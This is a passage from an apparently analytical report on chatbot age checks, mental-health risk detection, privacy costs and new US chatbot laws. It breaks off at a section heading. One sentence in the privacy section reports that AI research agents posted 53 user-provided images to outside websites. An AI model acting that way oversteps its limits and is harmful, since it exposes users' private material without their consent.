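Selfie checks don't work for a service that has only a user's words. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this case. A language model searches the conversation for signs of the user's stage of life, such as exams, parents' rules, rent or work shifts, and must quote the words it relies on. It must also work out whom each clue describes, since a mother might be asking about her son's exam. If the evidence is too thin, the system treats the user as an adult, the opposite of OpenAI's rule.

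The system was tested on 1,665 computer-generated Chinese dialogues, half of them from simulated minors, in which nobody stated their age. It found 90.4% of the minors, and 93.6% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 6% of the adults.

The 93.6% figure depends on half of the users being minors. With the same error rates and the 900 million users in the illustration above, the system would flag about 90 million minors and 50 million adults, and only 65% of its flags would be right.

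The adults in the test were deliberately hard to classify. Many were university students or people preparing for professional exams, so the system might make fewer mistakes with ordinary adults. But real teenagers may write less than the simulated ones, or pretend to be older. Some conversations may also not contain enough information to classify the user. When 50 people read 40 dialogues chosen to include many hard ones, they were right 73% of the time overall but only 55% on the borderline cases, which is little better than guessing.

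Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results don't show how the system would perform on a real platform. They advise against using its output alone to trigger any serious automatic action.

### Why a laboratory figure isn't enough

Laboratory tests usually cover only one component of the process a user goes through. None of the 85 publications that Ma and colleagues reviewed evaluated a complete process, from the user's evidence to the service's final decision. They also found that average error is a poor guide to accuracy for people close to the age limit, and that no publication reported how often a system was wrong about 15-year-olds. NIST's tables do include that figure for photographs, which are only the start of the process. Depending on the algorithm, between 0.4% and 34% of 15-year-olds passed as 25 or over.

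A teenager may get several attempts. When NIST ran the algorithms on a one-minute video, their estimates shifted as the man in it smiled, frowned or took off his glasses. If such errors were random, a 17-year-old with a 6.7% chance of passing would have a 19% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The true increase would be smaller, because a teenager who looks 25 will usually pass the first time.

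Some teenagers will also cheat. NIST didn't test disguises, make-up or fake video. Ma and colleagues note that parents often help their children get past age checks, and better face analysis can't stop a parent from showing their own face to the camera.

The error rate also depends on the audience. Using data from Yoti and figures on driving licences, Educated Guesswork estimated that face checks would wrongly turn away about 7% of adults on Facebook but 13.5% on Pornhub, whose users are younger. Identity documents would wrongly turn away about 11% on Facebook and 13.5% on Pornhub, because many American adults don't have a driving licence. So a document can be more accurate evidence of a person's age and still exclude more people overall.

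Letting people prove their age with either a selfie or an identity document helps, but it still leaves out many of the youngest adults. Educated Guesswork estimated that about 20% of American 18-year-olds could pass neither check, assuming that failing one doesn't make failing the other more likely. This is a weakness in ChatGPT's appeal procedure, which relies on these two checks. A 45-year-old teacher mistaken for a pupil can easily correct the error, but a 19-year-old is probably more likely to need an appeal, and more likely to fail it.

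Error rates by age would be more useful than a single figure. Rules proposed in New York would let an age check wrongly accept up to 15% of 17-year-olds, but only 8% of 16-year-olds and 2% of 14- and 15-year-olds. Readers can't tell from an overall miss rate of 12% whether a system meets those limits.

### Looking for a rare illness

Psychosis is much harder to detect reliably than age because so few users have it. If 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, a detector that catches 90% of those 700 people finds 630 and misses 70. How useful its flags are then depends almost entirely on how many of the other 999,300 users it flags by mistake.

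| Other users wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 630 | about 9,990 | 6% |
| 0.1% | 630 | about 1,000 | 39% |
| 0.01% | 630 | about 100 | 86% |

The detection rate and the three false alarm rates are assumptions. A detector that is right about 99% of unaffected users would still produce about 16 wrong flags for every right one. Catching all 700 affected users instead of 630 would raise the positive predictive value only from 5.9% to 6.5%, so making the flags much more trustworthy requires reducing false alarms.

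The 0.07% figure comes from OpenAI's detection system, so the true base rate is uncertain. It would be 0.14% if the system missed half of the affected users and raised no false alarms, or 0.035% if it missed nobody but half of its flags were wrong.

A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of users would have produced an estimate of about 1%, well above OpenAI's 0.07%. If OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, the system must have wrongly flagged fewer than 0.07% of users, and the first row of the table is too pessimistic. But detectors often achieve such a low rate by flagging only the clearest cases. That may be acceptable for estimating a share of users, but it could be dangerous in a safeguard, which would miss people whose cases are less obvious.

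False alarms also build up over time. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users each week, and each week's errors were independent, about 5% of them would be flagged at least once within a year. But the same novelists and horror fans would probably trigger it repeatedly, so fewer people would be flagged, but each more often.

A second check can remove many of these errors. If the first detector wrongly flags 1% of users, and the second check confirms 90% of the right flags but only 5% of the wrong ones, 567 right flags and about 500 wrong ones would remain. The positive predictive value would rise from 6% to 53%. However, the two checks together would miss 133 of the 700 people, up from 70 with the first detector alone.

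If people do the second check, the first detector has to be fairly accurate. At ChatGPT's scale, even the 0.1% false alarm rate would result in nearly 1.5 million flags a week. Spending five minutes on each would require about 3,000 full-time reviewers. With a 1% rate, it would require about 20,000.

### What suicide research adds

Suicide researchers have struggled with low base rates for decades. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from studies of more than 14 million people. Most of the models ranked people by risk well, but typically 1% or fewer of the people they classified as likely to die by suicide did so.

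A chatbot's task is easier in one respect, because it can respond to what a person is writing now, whereas most of those models tried to predict a death months or years ahead from health records. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about twice its figure for psychosis and mania. If a chatbot detected 90% of cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of other users, 57% of its flags for suicidal planning would be right, compared with 39% for psychosis and mania.

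Those flags would correctly identify suicidal planning, but that is very different from predicting a death. About 13 million American adults seriously consider suicide in a year, and about 49,000 people in the country die by it. If each flag were treated as a prediction of death, even a perfect detector of suicidal thoughts would be wrong more than 99% of the time. Someone who is considering suicide still needs help, whether or not they would have died.

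In 2022, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advised clinicians not to use risk scales to predict suicide or to decide who should receive treatment. A chatbot company could follow the same principle by offering crisis information to anyone who mentions suicidal thoughts, not only to people with high risk scores. It could save its more accurate and expensive checks for deciding whether to contact someone else.

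### What each mistake costs

Being moved to ChatGPT's teen mode by mistake is usually a nuisance for an adult, and perhaps an indignity, but it does far less harm than losing a Claude account.

A teenager whom the age check misses keeps the adult version. This may do no harm to a 17-year-old who wants help with chemistry, but it could be serious for a 14-year-old who is falling in love with a character. The harm also depends on what the adult version allows. Allowing erotic chats, for example, would make each missed minor a more serious error without changing the error rate. OpenAI's advisers unanimously opposed its plan for such chats, partly because they expected minors to get past the protections, and the company postponed the plan in March 2026, The Decoder reported.

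A mistaken message to a relative is hard to take back. The user might have been writing a novel, or the relative might be controlling or violent. After one such mistake, the user may also stop telling the chatbot anything important.

Missing a crisis is the worst of these errors because it can end in death, and it is especially bad when detecting the crisis would have triggered a strong response. The missing parental alerts that Fowler described were potentially serious because a parent at home can help much more than a banner can.

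A service can compare these costs with a simple rule. If a right response does an amount of good B and a mistaken one does an amount of harm C, the response is worth making when the positive predictive value is greater than

C ÷ (B + C).

The values in this table are only examples, and people will reasonably disagree about them.

| Response | One right response is worth | Positive predictive value needed |
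|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner | 100 mistaken ones | 1% |
| Message to a relative | 4 mistaken ones | 20% |
| Police visit | 1 mistaken one | 50% |

With these values, the psychosis detector whose flags are right 6% of the time is accurate enough to justify showing a banner, but not nearly enough to justify contacting a relative. The one whose flags are right 39% of the time could justify contacting a relative, but not a police visit.

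In the age illustration, 69% of flags were right, so teen mode passes the same test unless restricting an adult does more than twice as much harm as protecting a minor does good. The more cautious setting is harder to defend because it would restrict about seven more adults for each extra minor it protects. It makes sense only if protecting a minor does at least about seven times as much good as restricting an adult does harm.

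Many false positives are acceptable when the response is mild, but too many can lead people to ignore the correct flags as well. A user who sees a helpline banner every day will stop reading it, and a parent who receives 16 false alerts for every real one may ignore the real one.

A service may not need a detector for the mildest responses. At a base rate of 0.07%, a message shown to everyone reaches about 1,428 unaffected people for each person with signs of psychosis or mania. If the benefit to that person outweighs the very small burden on the others, the service can show the message to everyone and avoid missing anybody.

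## What does each approach cost in privacy?

Age verification puts users' identities at risk, and thieves have already stolen identity documents that people submitted to prove their age. Risk detection puts at risk what users confide. Its harm is harder to see, because people who know that software scans for suicidal thoughts may stop mentioning them. Adults who prove their age to OpenAI end age prediction on their ChatGPT accounts, but OpenAI still scans their conversations for signs of danger, so they face both risks.

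### What each method collects from ChatGPT users

| | Document or selfie check | Age prediction | Risk detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data used | Identity document, live selfie or both | Topics, times of use, age of the account | Messages and behaviour, sometimes from earlier conversations |
| Whose data | Mainly adults who dispute a prediction | Users who haven't proved their age | All users |
| Who sees it | Persona, the outside company that does the check | OpenAI's software | OpenAI's software, and its staff after a flag |
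| Kept for | Up to seven days | No stated period | No stated period for notes about risk |
| What a leak would reveal | Name, face and often home address | Which users are probably children | Who has talked about suicide or violence |

The seven-day limit comes from OpenAI's description of what Persona does. OpenAI says it receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and users may cover the document number before photographing the document. Storing identity data and conversations separately protects users, because a thief who broke into Persona would learn who someone was but not what they had told ChatGPT.

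Even a record that an age check took place can reveal something private. In *Privacy-Preserving Age Verification*, the computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2025) points out that if only sexual content requires proof of age, anyone in the checker's database evidently wanted to see it. A record of a check for an erotic companion app could damage a marriage, while one for ChatGPT reveals little.

Age prediction collects no new data, since the messages are already on OpenAI's servers. But it generates new information about each user, including people who never agreed to an age check. An adult who objects can email OpenAI, but the most reliable way to avoid the analysis is to complete Persona's check, where it is available, and that requires information that is more identifying.

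### Stolen identity documents

In 2025, attackers broke into a company that handled customer support for the chat platform Discord and tried to extort money from Discord. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their identity documents exposed, according to Discord's *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025). SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach* reports that the attackers claimed to have more than 2 million. They may also have obtained names, email addresses and messages to support staff.

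The support company had used the photos to review appeals about age. ChatGPT's mistakes about age create a similar privacy risk, because every adult it wrongly puts in teen mode has a reason to send Persona a passport or a selfie.

A much larger theft came to light in September 2026. KrebsOnSecurity (2026), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, found a criminal service selling scans of more than 153 million North American driving licences. The identity-checking company IDScan.net then confirmed that an intruder may have copied its customers' data, as Smalley (2026) reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver’s license scans*. The scans Krebs traced seem to have come from places such as car rental counters and a cannabis shop, so this was not a breach of chatbot age checks, though it involved the same kind of document. A criminal can use a stolen licence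 to open credit in its owner's name. People also cannot change their face as they would a leaked password, and image-matching software could help a violent partner find someone who has fled.

The thieves said they had copied new scans for over a year, which suggests that quick deletion offers only limited protection. Suppose 20 million adults a year sent documents to a company that deleted each one after seven days. The company would hold about 380,000 documents at any time, so a thief who got in once could steal about 2% of the year's total, while one who stayed undetected all year could copy all of them.

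In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files openly accessible online. Gioino (2026), in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*, reported that the files described 269 possible checks, including comparing faces with watchlists and searching for news that linked a person to terrorism. Persona's chief executive, Rick Song, said the files were code that already runs on users' devices and did not amount to a major vulnerability. He added that clients choose which checks they need, and that an age check needs fewer than an employer's background check. Vorkul (2026), in *Wer dein Gesicht scannt, wenn du dich online verifizierst*, also found that Persona's checks can go far beyond confirming identity. Users can't easily tell which checks a service has ordered.

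### Proving age without revealing identity

Cryptography can separate proof of age from the identity behind it. Bellovin's design uses a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. It has four steps:

1. The user shows documents to an identity provider, which checks them and issues a primary credential with a secret key.
2. The user's browser obtains a supply of subcredentials, each recording only that the holder is over 18. Nobody can link these to one another or to the primary credential.
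3. The browser uses a subcredential to log in to a second organisation, called a certificate authority. This organisation confirms that the subcredential comes from a trusted identity provider and issues a short-lived certificate.
4. The browser presents the certificate to the chatbot service, which learns that the user is over 18 but not who they are.

The identity provider and the certificate authority must be separate organisations, because a single organisation doing both jobs would know too much about each user. Users' internet addresses could also identify them, so Bellovin recommends sending requests through Tor, a network that hides those addresses.

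The European Union has an app that works on a similar principle. According to *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026), platforms see only a cryptographic proof, but people need a government identity document or similar credential to set up the app. Kolas worries that hackers, helped by increasingly capable AI, will attack the setup stage.

A cryptographic proof of age lets people use a chatbot without showing the service their passport, but their anonymity would often be incomplete. Many users log in with an email address, pay by card and talk about their families and jobs.

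### The practical limits of cryptographic proof

Bellovin thinks the technical problem is fairly straightforward but the legal, economic and social obstacles may be insurmountable. In July 2026, he repeated in *Anonymous age verification* that users can prove their age anonymously if they can satisfy an identity provider.

That condition is the biggest obstacle in countries without a national identity card, such as the United States and Britain. Bellovin imagines Chris, an older American who doesn't drive and lives with an adult child in the countryside. Chris has to order an old birth certificate, perhaps from another state, find other documents, and persuade the child to drive 80 kilometres or more to an office that issues photo ID. Chris may then have nowhere safe to store the credential, because the only available computer belongs to the family or a public library.

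Adults might also lend their credentials to minors. The design discourages this because anyone who has the secret key to a subcredential can work out the key to the primary one. But an owner who uses the primary credential only to prove age has little to lose. Linking it to a bank account or a job would make people guard it, but would also give whoever can revoke it great power over them. An authoritarian government could cut a critic off from social media and banking in one step.

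If websites pay for the checks, they may choose cheap providers with few offices, and people who want to cheat will look for careless providers. Governments could audit the providers, but auditors need logs, which would probably contain names, addresses and ages.

KGI's *Age Assurance Online* (2026) found that many of the most private designs are not widely available. It recommends that services accept several kinds of evidence, so that users can choose the most private option they have.

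### What risk detection can record

Risk detection requires no document, but it analyses conversations in which people may describe their marriages, illnesses and fears. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that when the company's software flags an account or conversation, trained staff assess it in context. They may look at the surrounding conversation and at patterns of behaviour over time, so one alarming sentence can lead them to read much more. OpenAI limits the reviewers' access and binds them to confidentiality.

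The software can also leave a record. OpenAI keeps safety summaries, which are notes that carry a serious concern into later conversations, for a "limited time" that it hasn't specified. Turning off memory doesn't turn off this feature. OpenAI may also keep a temporary chat for up to 30 days, even though the chat doesn't appear in the user's history, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*.

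A court can override a company's promise to delete users' chats. OpenAI normally removes a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. In 2025, during a lawsuit brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep deleted consumer chats. That duty ended on September 26, but in October the company was still storing some data from April to September, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). A user who deleted a conversation about suicide that summer couldn't be sure that OpenAI had erased it.

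Private material can also leak without being stolen. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its research agents had posted 53 user-provided images to outside websites. The company said it couldn't trace the images to individual users, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Says Rogue AI Agents Posted 53 User Images Online* (2026).

### Health data without a doctor

European data protection law gives special protection to data about health. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that information that indirectly reveals a sensitive fact can have the same protection, so a note that a user may be suicidal would probably qualify even though no doctor wrote it. A company needs a specific legal ground to handle this data, such as the user's explicit consent. The law also makes an exception for protecting someone's life, but only when the person is unable to consent. This exception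 fits an emergency better than routine scanning of all users.

American law has larger gaps. The federal health privacy law, HIPAA, covers most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle data for them. It generally doesn't cover what a person tells an ordinary chatbot, so the same disclosure can have much weaker protection in ChatGPT than in a clinic's records. Some states go further. Washington's My Health My Data Act, for example, covers mental health information that a company infers from other data.

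### Police, insurers and employers

OpenAI keeps its criteria for notifying the police flexible, so it can report a user who seems about to harm other people even if the user hasn't named a target, a method and a time. As of August 2025, the company didn't refer self-harm cases to the police, but a user who remembers only that "OpenAI calls the police" may not know this.

The risk from employers depends largely on which account a person uses. OpenAI says eligible business customers can retrieve employees' temporary chats through a compliance tool for 30 days. An employee who chooses a temporary chat to talk about depression may therefore leave a record that their employer can read.

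The worry that insurers could see users' conversations is more speculative. OpenAI describes sending alerts to parents, trusted contacts and the police, but not to insurers. An insurer might still obtain conversations through a lawsuit, such as a dispute over a life insurance claim.

### Will people stop confiding?

Many people confide in chatbots because they expect nothing to happen as a result. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) describes a survey of 202 people with recent mental health problems. Most often, they had turned to AI because telling another person seemed risky, not because they couldn't get care. They feared burdening their families, being judged, or setting off consequences they couldn't control. A chatbot that may alert a relative or a reviewer brings back some of those risks.

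People's behaviour with human helpers suggests that this fear can silence them. In *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, young adults described hiding suicidal thoughts from professionals because they feared being reported to the authorities or forcibly hospitalised. One student held back from a counsellor because they didn't know the reporting laws in the state where they were studying. A British crisis-line volunteer quoted in *Crisis-line workers’ perspectives on AI in suicide prevention* guessed that about 75% of texters in high-risk conversations stop replying once volunteers ask for a surname or address. He stressed that this was not a measured figure.

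Almost all the patients interviewed for *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health* thought it essential that a human step in if someone mentioned suicide, self-harm or harming others. The young people in *Designing Chatbots to Treat Depression in Youth* tended to see chatbots as more private than human therapists, and few raised privacy concerns. It was unclear whether they were unconcerned or had assumed that their data would be safe.

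None of this evidence compares what people write before and after they learn about monitoring, so the size of the effect is unknown. Even a moderate effect would make detection less useful. Suppose a detector catches 90% of people who write about suicidal plans. If monitoring leads a fifth of all the people who write about such plans to stop, the detector will catch only 72% of the original group. Those who stop will also miss any useful reply the chatbot might have given.

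The student's case suggests that uncertainty causes some of the harm. A service could state exactly what leads to human review, who else might hear about it and what they would be told. This could reassure the many users who would never trigger an alert, but it would also show a person who wants to hide a plan what to leave out.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Checking age on the user's device keeps some data away from companies. According to Gioino, Discord said in February 2026 that facial scans for its age checks never leave the device. But Discord had told some British users, in an earlier version of its help page, that Persona might store their information for up to seven days.

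A phone could also run a small risk detector that displays a crisis line without telling the company. The company would still receive the messages, because its servers have to answer them, but it wouldn't need to record that the user seemed suicidal. The drawback is that nobody could follow up.

OpenAI has designed a similar system for business customers. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns of misuse across conversations. The conversations stay on the customer's systems or are encrypted with keys the customer controls, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of a risk. Anthropic, by contrast, requires data logs, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

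OpenAI's Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Extending it to those plans would conflict with Trusted Contact, which relies on human reviewers to prevent mistaken messages to relatives. Reviewers who see only a category and a severity score can't tell whether a user is in danger or writing a novel. A service could ask the user's permission before a reviewer reads the conversation, but a person in crisis may not answer.

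Assessing only the chatbot's replies reduces the need for people to read and label users' messages, which was one reason Akpinar and colleagues chose this approach. This protects privacy only partly, because a reply such as "I'm sorry your wife left" reveals what the user wrote.

Ranjit Singh and Livia Garofalo of the research institute Data & Society want companies to collect little data and delete it by default. In Undark's *AI Chatbots Need Guardrails to Protect Users’ Mental Health*, they also oppose using private, high-risk conversations to train models without explicit consent that the user can withdraw. Yet they want companies to record when a system detected risk, how it responded and where it failed, so that outsiders can review its performance. A company could partly reconcile these aims by keeping counts of flags, responses and known failures after it deletes the conversations.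 Reviewers could then see how often a safeguard acted, but they would need some of the conversations to judge whether it acted correctly.

### One check or constant monitoring

A document check is very intrusive, but it takes only a few minutes, and most of the intrusion ends there if the company deletes the document. Once verified, an adult shouldn't need another check. Monitoring requires no effort from the user, but it continues for as long as they use the service. People will differ about which is worse. A woman hiding from a violent partner may be more afraid of her licence being leaked, while a man who talks to ChatGPT about his depression every night may object more to having his conversations analysed.

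Bellovin also warns that an adult could pass a single age check, then give or sell the login to a minor. To prevent this, a service has to repeat the check or monitor the account for signs that somebody else is using it. Age prediction is monitoring of this kind, but it ends once a user has verified their age, so it won't detect a verified parent handing the account to a 13-year-old.

A vulnerability-based safeguard has to check for danger repeatedly, because someone who is well in March may be suicidal in June. It can do this without keeping a record. A system that examines the current conversation, offers help and stores nothing about the risk is much less intrusive than one that builds up a history of a person's mental health, but it would miss dangers that emerge only across several conversations.

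## What does the law require for minors and for adults?

Chatbot laws include detailed protections for minors, basic ones for adults at risk of suicide, and almost none for adults with other vulnerabilities. California and New York already require companies to refer suicidal users of any age to a crisis service. From 2027, both states will also require companies to give adults of unknown age many of the protections meant for minors, which will be a strong reason to check everyone's age. Neither state's statutes mention psychosis, grief or cognitive decline. The closest provisions are a European Union ban on AI that exploits people's age or disability, and a Chinese draft with special duties towards older users.

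### California's first law

California's SB 243 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as those that can respond in a human-like way, meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over several conversations. *Adam's Law*, by the lawyers Eichen and Leong (2026), says the law probably covers some general assistants, since they can do this too. SB 243 exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and simple voice assistants.

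*Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) contains all three kinds of safeguard. The universal one requires a company to disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. That test is a poor fit for people like Thongbue Wongbandue, the cognitively impaired man who died on his way to meet a chatbot, because they may be fooled when a reasonable person would not be.

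The vulnerability-based safeguard concerns suicide and self-harm. A company may not let anyone use its chatbot unless it maintains a protocol for preventing content about these subjects. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or text line. A helpline banner seems to meet this referral requirement, since the law doesn't require human review or a call to anyone.

From July 2027, companies must also report each year how many of these referrals they made. The state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish the data, which should give outsiders their first regular figures on how often chatbots respond to a crisis. But the reports won't show whether anyone called the hotline.

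The age-based safeguards apply only when a company knows that a user is a minor. The company must then tell the minor that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. These safeguards don't cover a 15-year-old who enters a false date of birth unless the company learns that the user is a minor.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and this right belongs to adults as well as children.

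### Check everyone's age or treat everyone as a child

On September 10, 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, named Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), lets companies choose between determining each user's age and applying the main protections for children to every user.

On a phone, a company would learn a user's age from the operating system or app store. Under another California law, the person who sets up a device enters the user's age, and apps then receive an age bracket: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or adult. A web browser may not provide this signal, and the company must then reasonably determine that the user isn't a minor. Eichen and Leong explain that the state's proposed regulations would accept facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs, but not a date of birth that the user types in. So a teenager who lied when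 setting up a phone might pass as an adult in ChatGPT's app and then fail the check on its website.

A company that admits children must meet a long list of duties from July 1, 2027. It has to assess the risks to children before releasing a new chatbot, and take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- claiming to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest in a child
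- praising a child excessively
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
- discouraging a child from taking breaks or from telling a suitable adult about a health or safety concern

By default, the chatbot must not remember earlier conversations or send push notifications. A child can use it for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent with a linked account can change these settings.

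If a company concludes there is a real risk that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm very soon, SB 1119 also requires it to alert a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to a crisis line, not just a hotline number. An adult in the same danger is entitled only to the referral in SB 243.

A company can treat every user as a child, but adults would be hard to persuade to accept this, because they would be limited to two hours a day until the company actually knew that they were not children. The limit would interrupt the all-day sessions often described in reports of delusions, but few companies are likely to impose it on paying customers when they can check ages instead. A company can also avoid most of the law by excluding minors, as Anthropic does. It would then have to determine users' ages and publish a description of its method.

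SB 1119 removes SB 243's duties towards known minors on January 1, 2027, but most of the replacement duties start six months later. During those six months, California law seems not to require companies to give break reminders to users they know are minors.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Children who suffer actual harm can also sue. Companies must have an independent audit by 2029, although those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

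### New York's suicide protocol

New York's first AI companion law applies the same rules to users of all ages. Its text, in AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025), requires companies to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and self-harm in what users write, and to refer those users to a crisis service. Companies must also tell all users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of a conversation (though no more than once a day) and at least every three hours after that. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

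An impaired adult would receive this notice whether or not a reasonable person would have been fooled. But the law defines an AI companion narrowly. The system must remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Systems primarily designed and marketed for research, technical help or efficiency are exempt. A general assistant is therefore less likely to be covered by this law than by California's.

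### The twelve features that New York will bar

The second law, S9051B, is much broader. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on October 28, 2026, and it applies from January 1, 2027. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave June 1 instead and that an approval memo attached to the bill could change the date.

It covers any generative AI system that gives ongoing, adaptive responses in ordinary language. A research or customer service tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics, so ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all appear to be covered, though no court or regulator has confirmed this. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature:

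1. suggesting that the chatbot is a human or a human character, is alive or feels emotions
2. implying a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them
3. giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals
4. flattery or sycophancy
5. raising the user's emotions without being asked
6. using personal or health information from more than twelve hours ago or from any earlier session
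7. deceiving minors about the chatbot's mechanical, non-sentient nature
8. simulating companionship or deceiving minors in other ways that the attorney general identifies
9. promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse
10. encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help
11. putting engagement ahead of the chatbot's safety guardrails
12. sexually explicit material

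Some of these rules are hard to apply. If a 16-year-old asks which of two essay openings is better, the answer could count as a personal opinion. A history lesson in which the chatbot plays Abraham Lincoln could break the first rule. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told the Associated Press that the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

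New York's rule on old information could also restrict a useful safeguard. OpenAI's safety summaries carry a concern about suicide from one conversation into later ones, which seems to count as using health information from an earlier session. California exempts information needed for a child's safety from its limit on memory, but New York's text has no such exemption.

The fifth rule raises a similar doubt. If a teenager writes something bleak, a careful chatbot might ask whether he is thinking of suicide. A company could argue that the law permits this question as a direct response to his message, but a cautious company might train its model to ask less often. The earlier law still requires companies to detect and address suicidal thoughts, so they will have to satisfy both laws.

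### What happens to an adult whose age is unchecked

S9051B is written to protect minors, but it also restricts what companies can offer adults. A company may provide the barred features only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't one. If a company hasn't checked a 50-year-old's age, it can only offer her a chatbot without flattery, opinions or memory of her personal affairs.

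Once she passes the check, S9051B no longer restricts what the company can offer her. This matters for the man in the first section who believed at 3 a.m. that a chatbot had chosen him for a mission. While his age is unconfirmed, the chatbot may not flatter him, imply a special relationship or encourage him to keep secrets. Once he proves that he is 36, the law no longer prohibits any of this. It also doesn't forbid the chatbot from encouraging him to harm himself, although other laws may.

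The same would apply to griefbots, which are chatbots that speak as a dead person. Because a griefbot suggests that it is a real person, a New York company will have to confirm that a mourner is an adult before offering one. The law does not protect adult mourners from dependence or invented memories afterwards.

### Age checks, deletion and penalties

Until New York's attorney general issues rules, S9051B sets its own standards for age checks. Companies must offer more than one method, and each must reasonably guard against circumvention. A company can take a user's word only if the user claims to be a minor.

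At least one method must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the company. News reports tended to simplify this. *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* (LaCasse) said that one method must not rely on a government document, and *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) quoted officials as saying that it must not "depend solely" on one. The law's text permits more than LaCasse's version does. A selfie check would qualify, and so would an anonymous proof of age like Steven Bellovin's, even though it starts from a passport.

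The attorney general's rules could also determine how accurate the age checks must be. S9051B refers to the methods allowed under New York's law on addictive social media feeds. The proposed rules for that law contain the error limits mentioned earlier for each age. If those limits become final, OpenAI will have to ensure that ChatGPT's age prediction meets them or use another method in New York.

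In New York, companies must delete information collected for an age check immediately after the attempt, unless another law requires them to keep it, and can't use it for anything else. Persona may keep ChatGPT users' documents and selfies for up to seven days, which seems too long under this rule. It is less clear how the rule applies to age prediction, because ChatGPT collects users' messages mainly to answer them.

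Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Users can't sue under it, so an injured New Yorker has to complain to the attorney general or rely on another law. Courts can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. The law doesn't define what counts as one violation. If each affected user counted as one, a mistake involving 10,000 people could cost a company up to $250 million.

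### Other states

JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature, counted 16 states with chatbot laws by the end of July 2026, and found that ten of the bills passed had specific provisions for minors. LaCasse counted 12 states by July, presumably using a narrower definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 126 proposed bills in 37 states.

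Most of these laws protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is one. Colorado is an exception. Eichen and Leong report that its 2026 law requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, and its draft rules would accept largely the same methods as California's.

### Two bills in Congress

Two bipartisan Senate bills, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, and the CHATBOT Act, introduced in April 2026, take opposite positions on age checks (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger Children*).

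| | GUARD Act | CHATBOT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | Required, and a typed date of birth is not enough | Not required |
| Under 13 | No companion chatbots | An account managed by a parent |
| 13 to 17 | No companion chatbots | A parent's consent |
| Adults | Age check, and notices that the chatbot is AI | Little change |
| Enforcement | State attorneys general, with criminal fines of up to $250,000 for some offences | Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private lawsuits |
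| Chatbots covered | Any AI chatbot offered to users | Only platforms whose main function is a chatbot |

To protect privacy, the CHATBOT Act's sponsors left out mandatory age checks. As a result, its parental controls would apply only to users whom a company has already identified as children. A 12-year-old who claims to be 20 would mostly not be covered. The GUARD Act would cover that child if the age check worked, but it would also require every adult to go through the check.

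Nhando found that neither bill would require a company to do anything when a user becomes suicidal during a conversation. In this respect, both are weaker than the laws already in force in California and New York.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. As of May 21, the bill was awaiting a vote by the full Senate. In late October, Levy reported that Congress was still doing little to regulate AI.

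### The federal push against state laws

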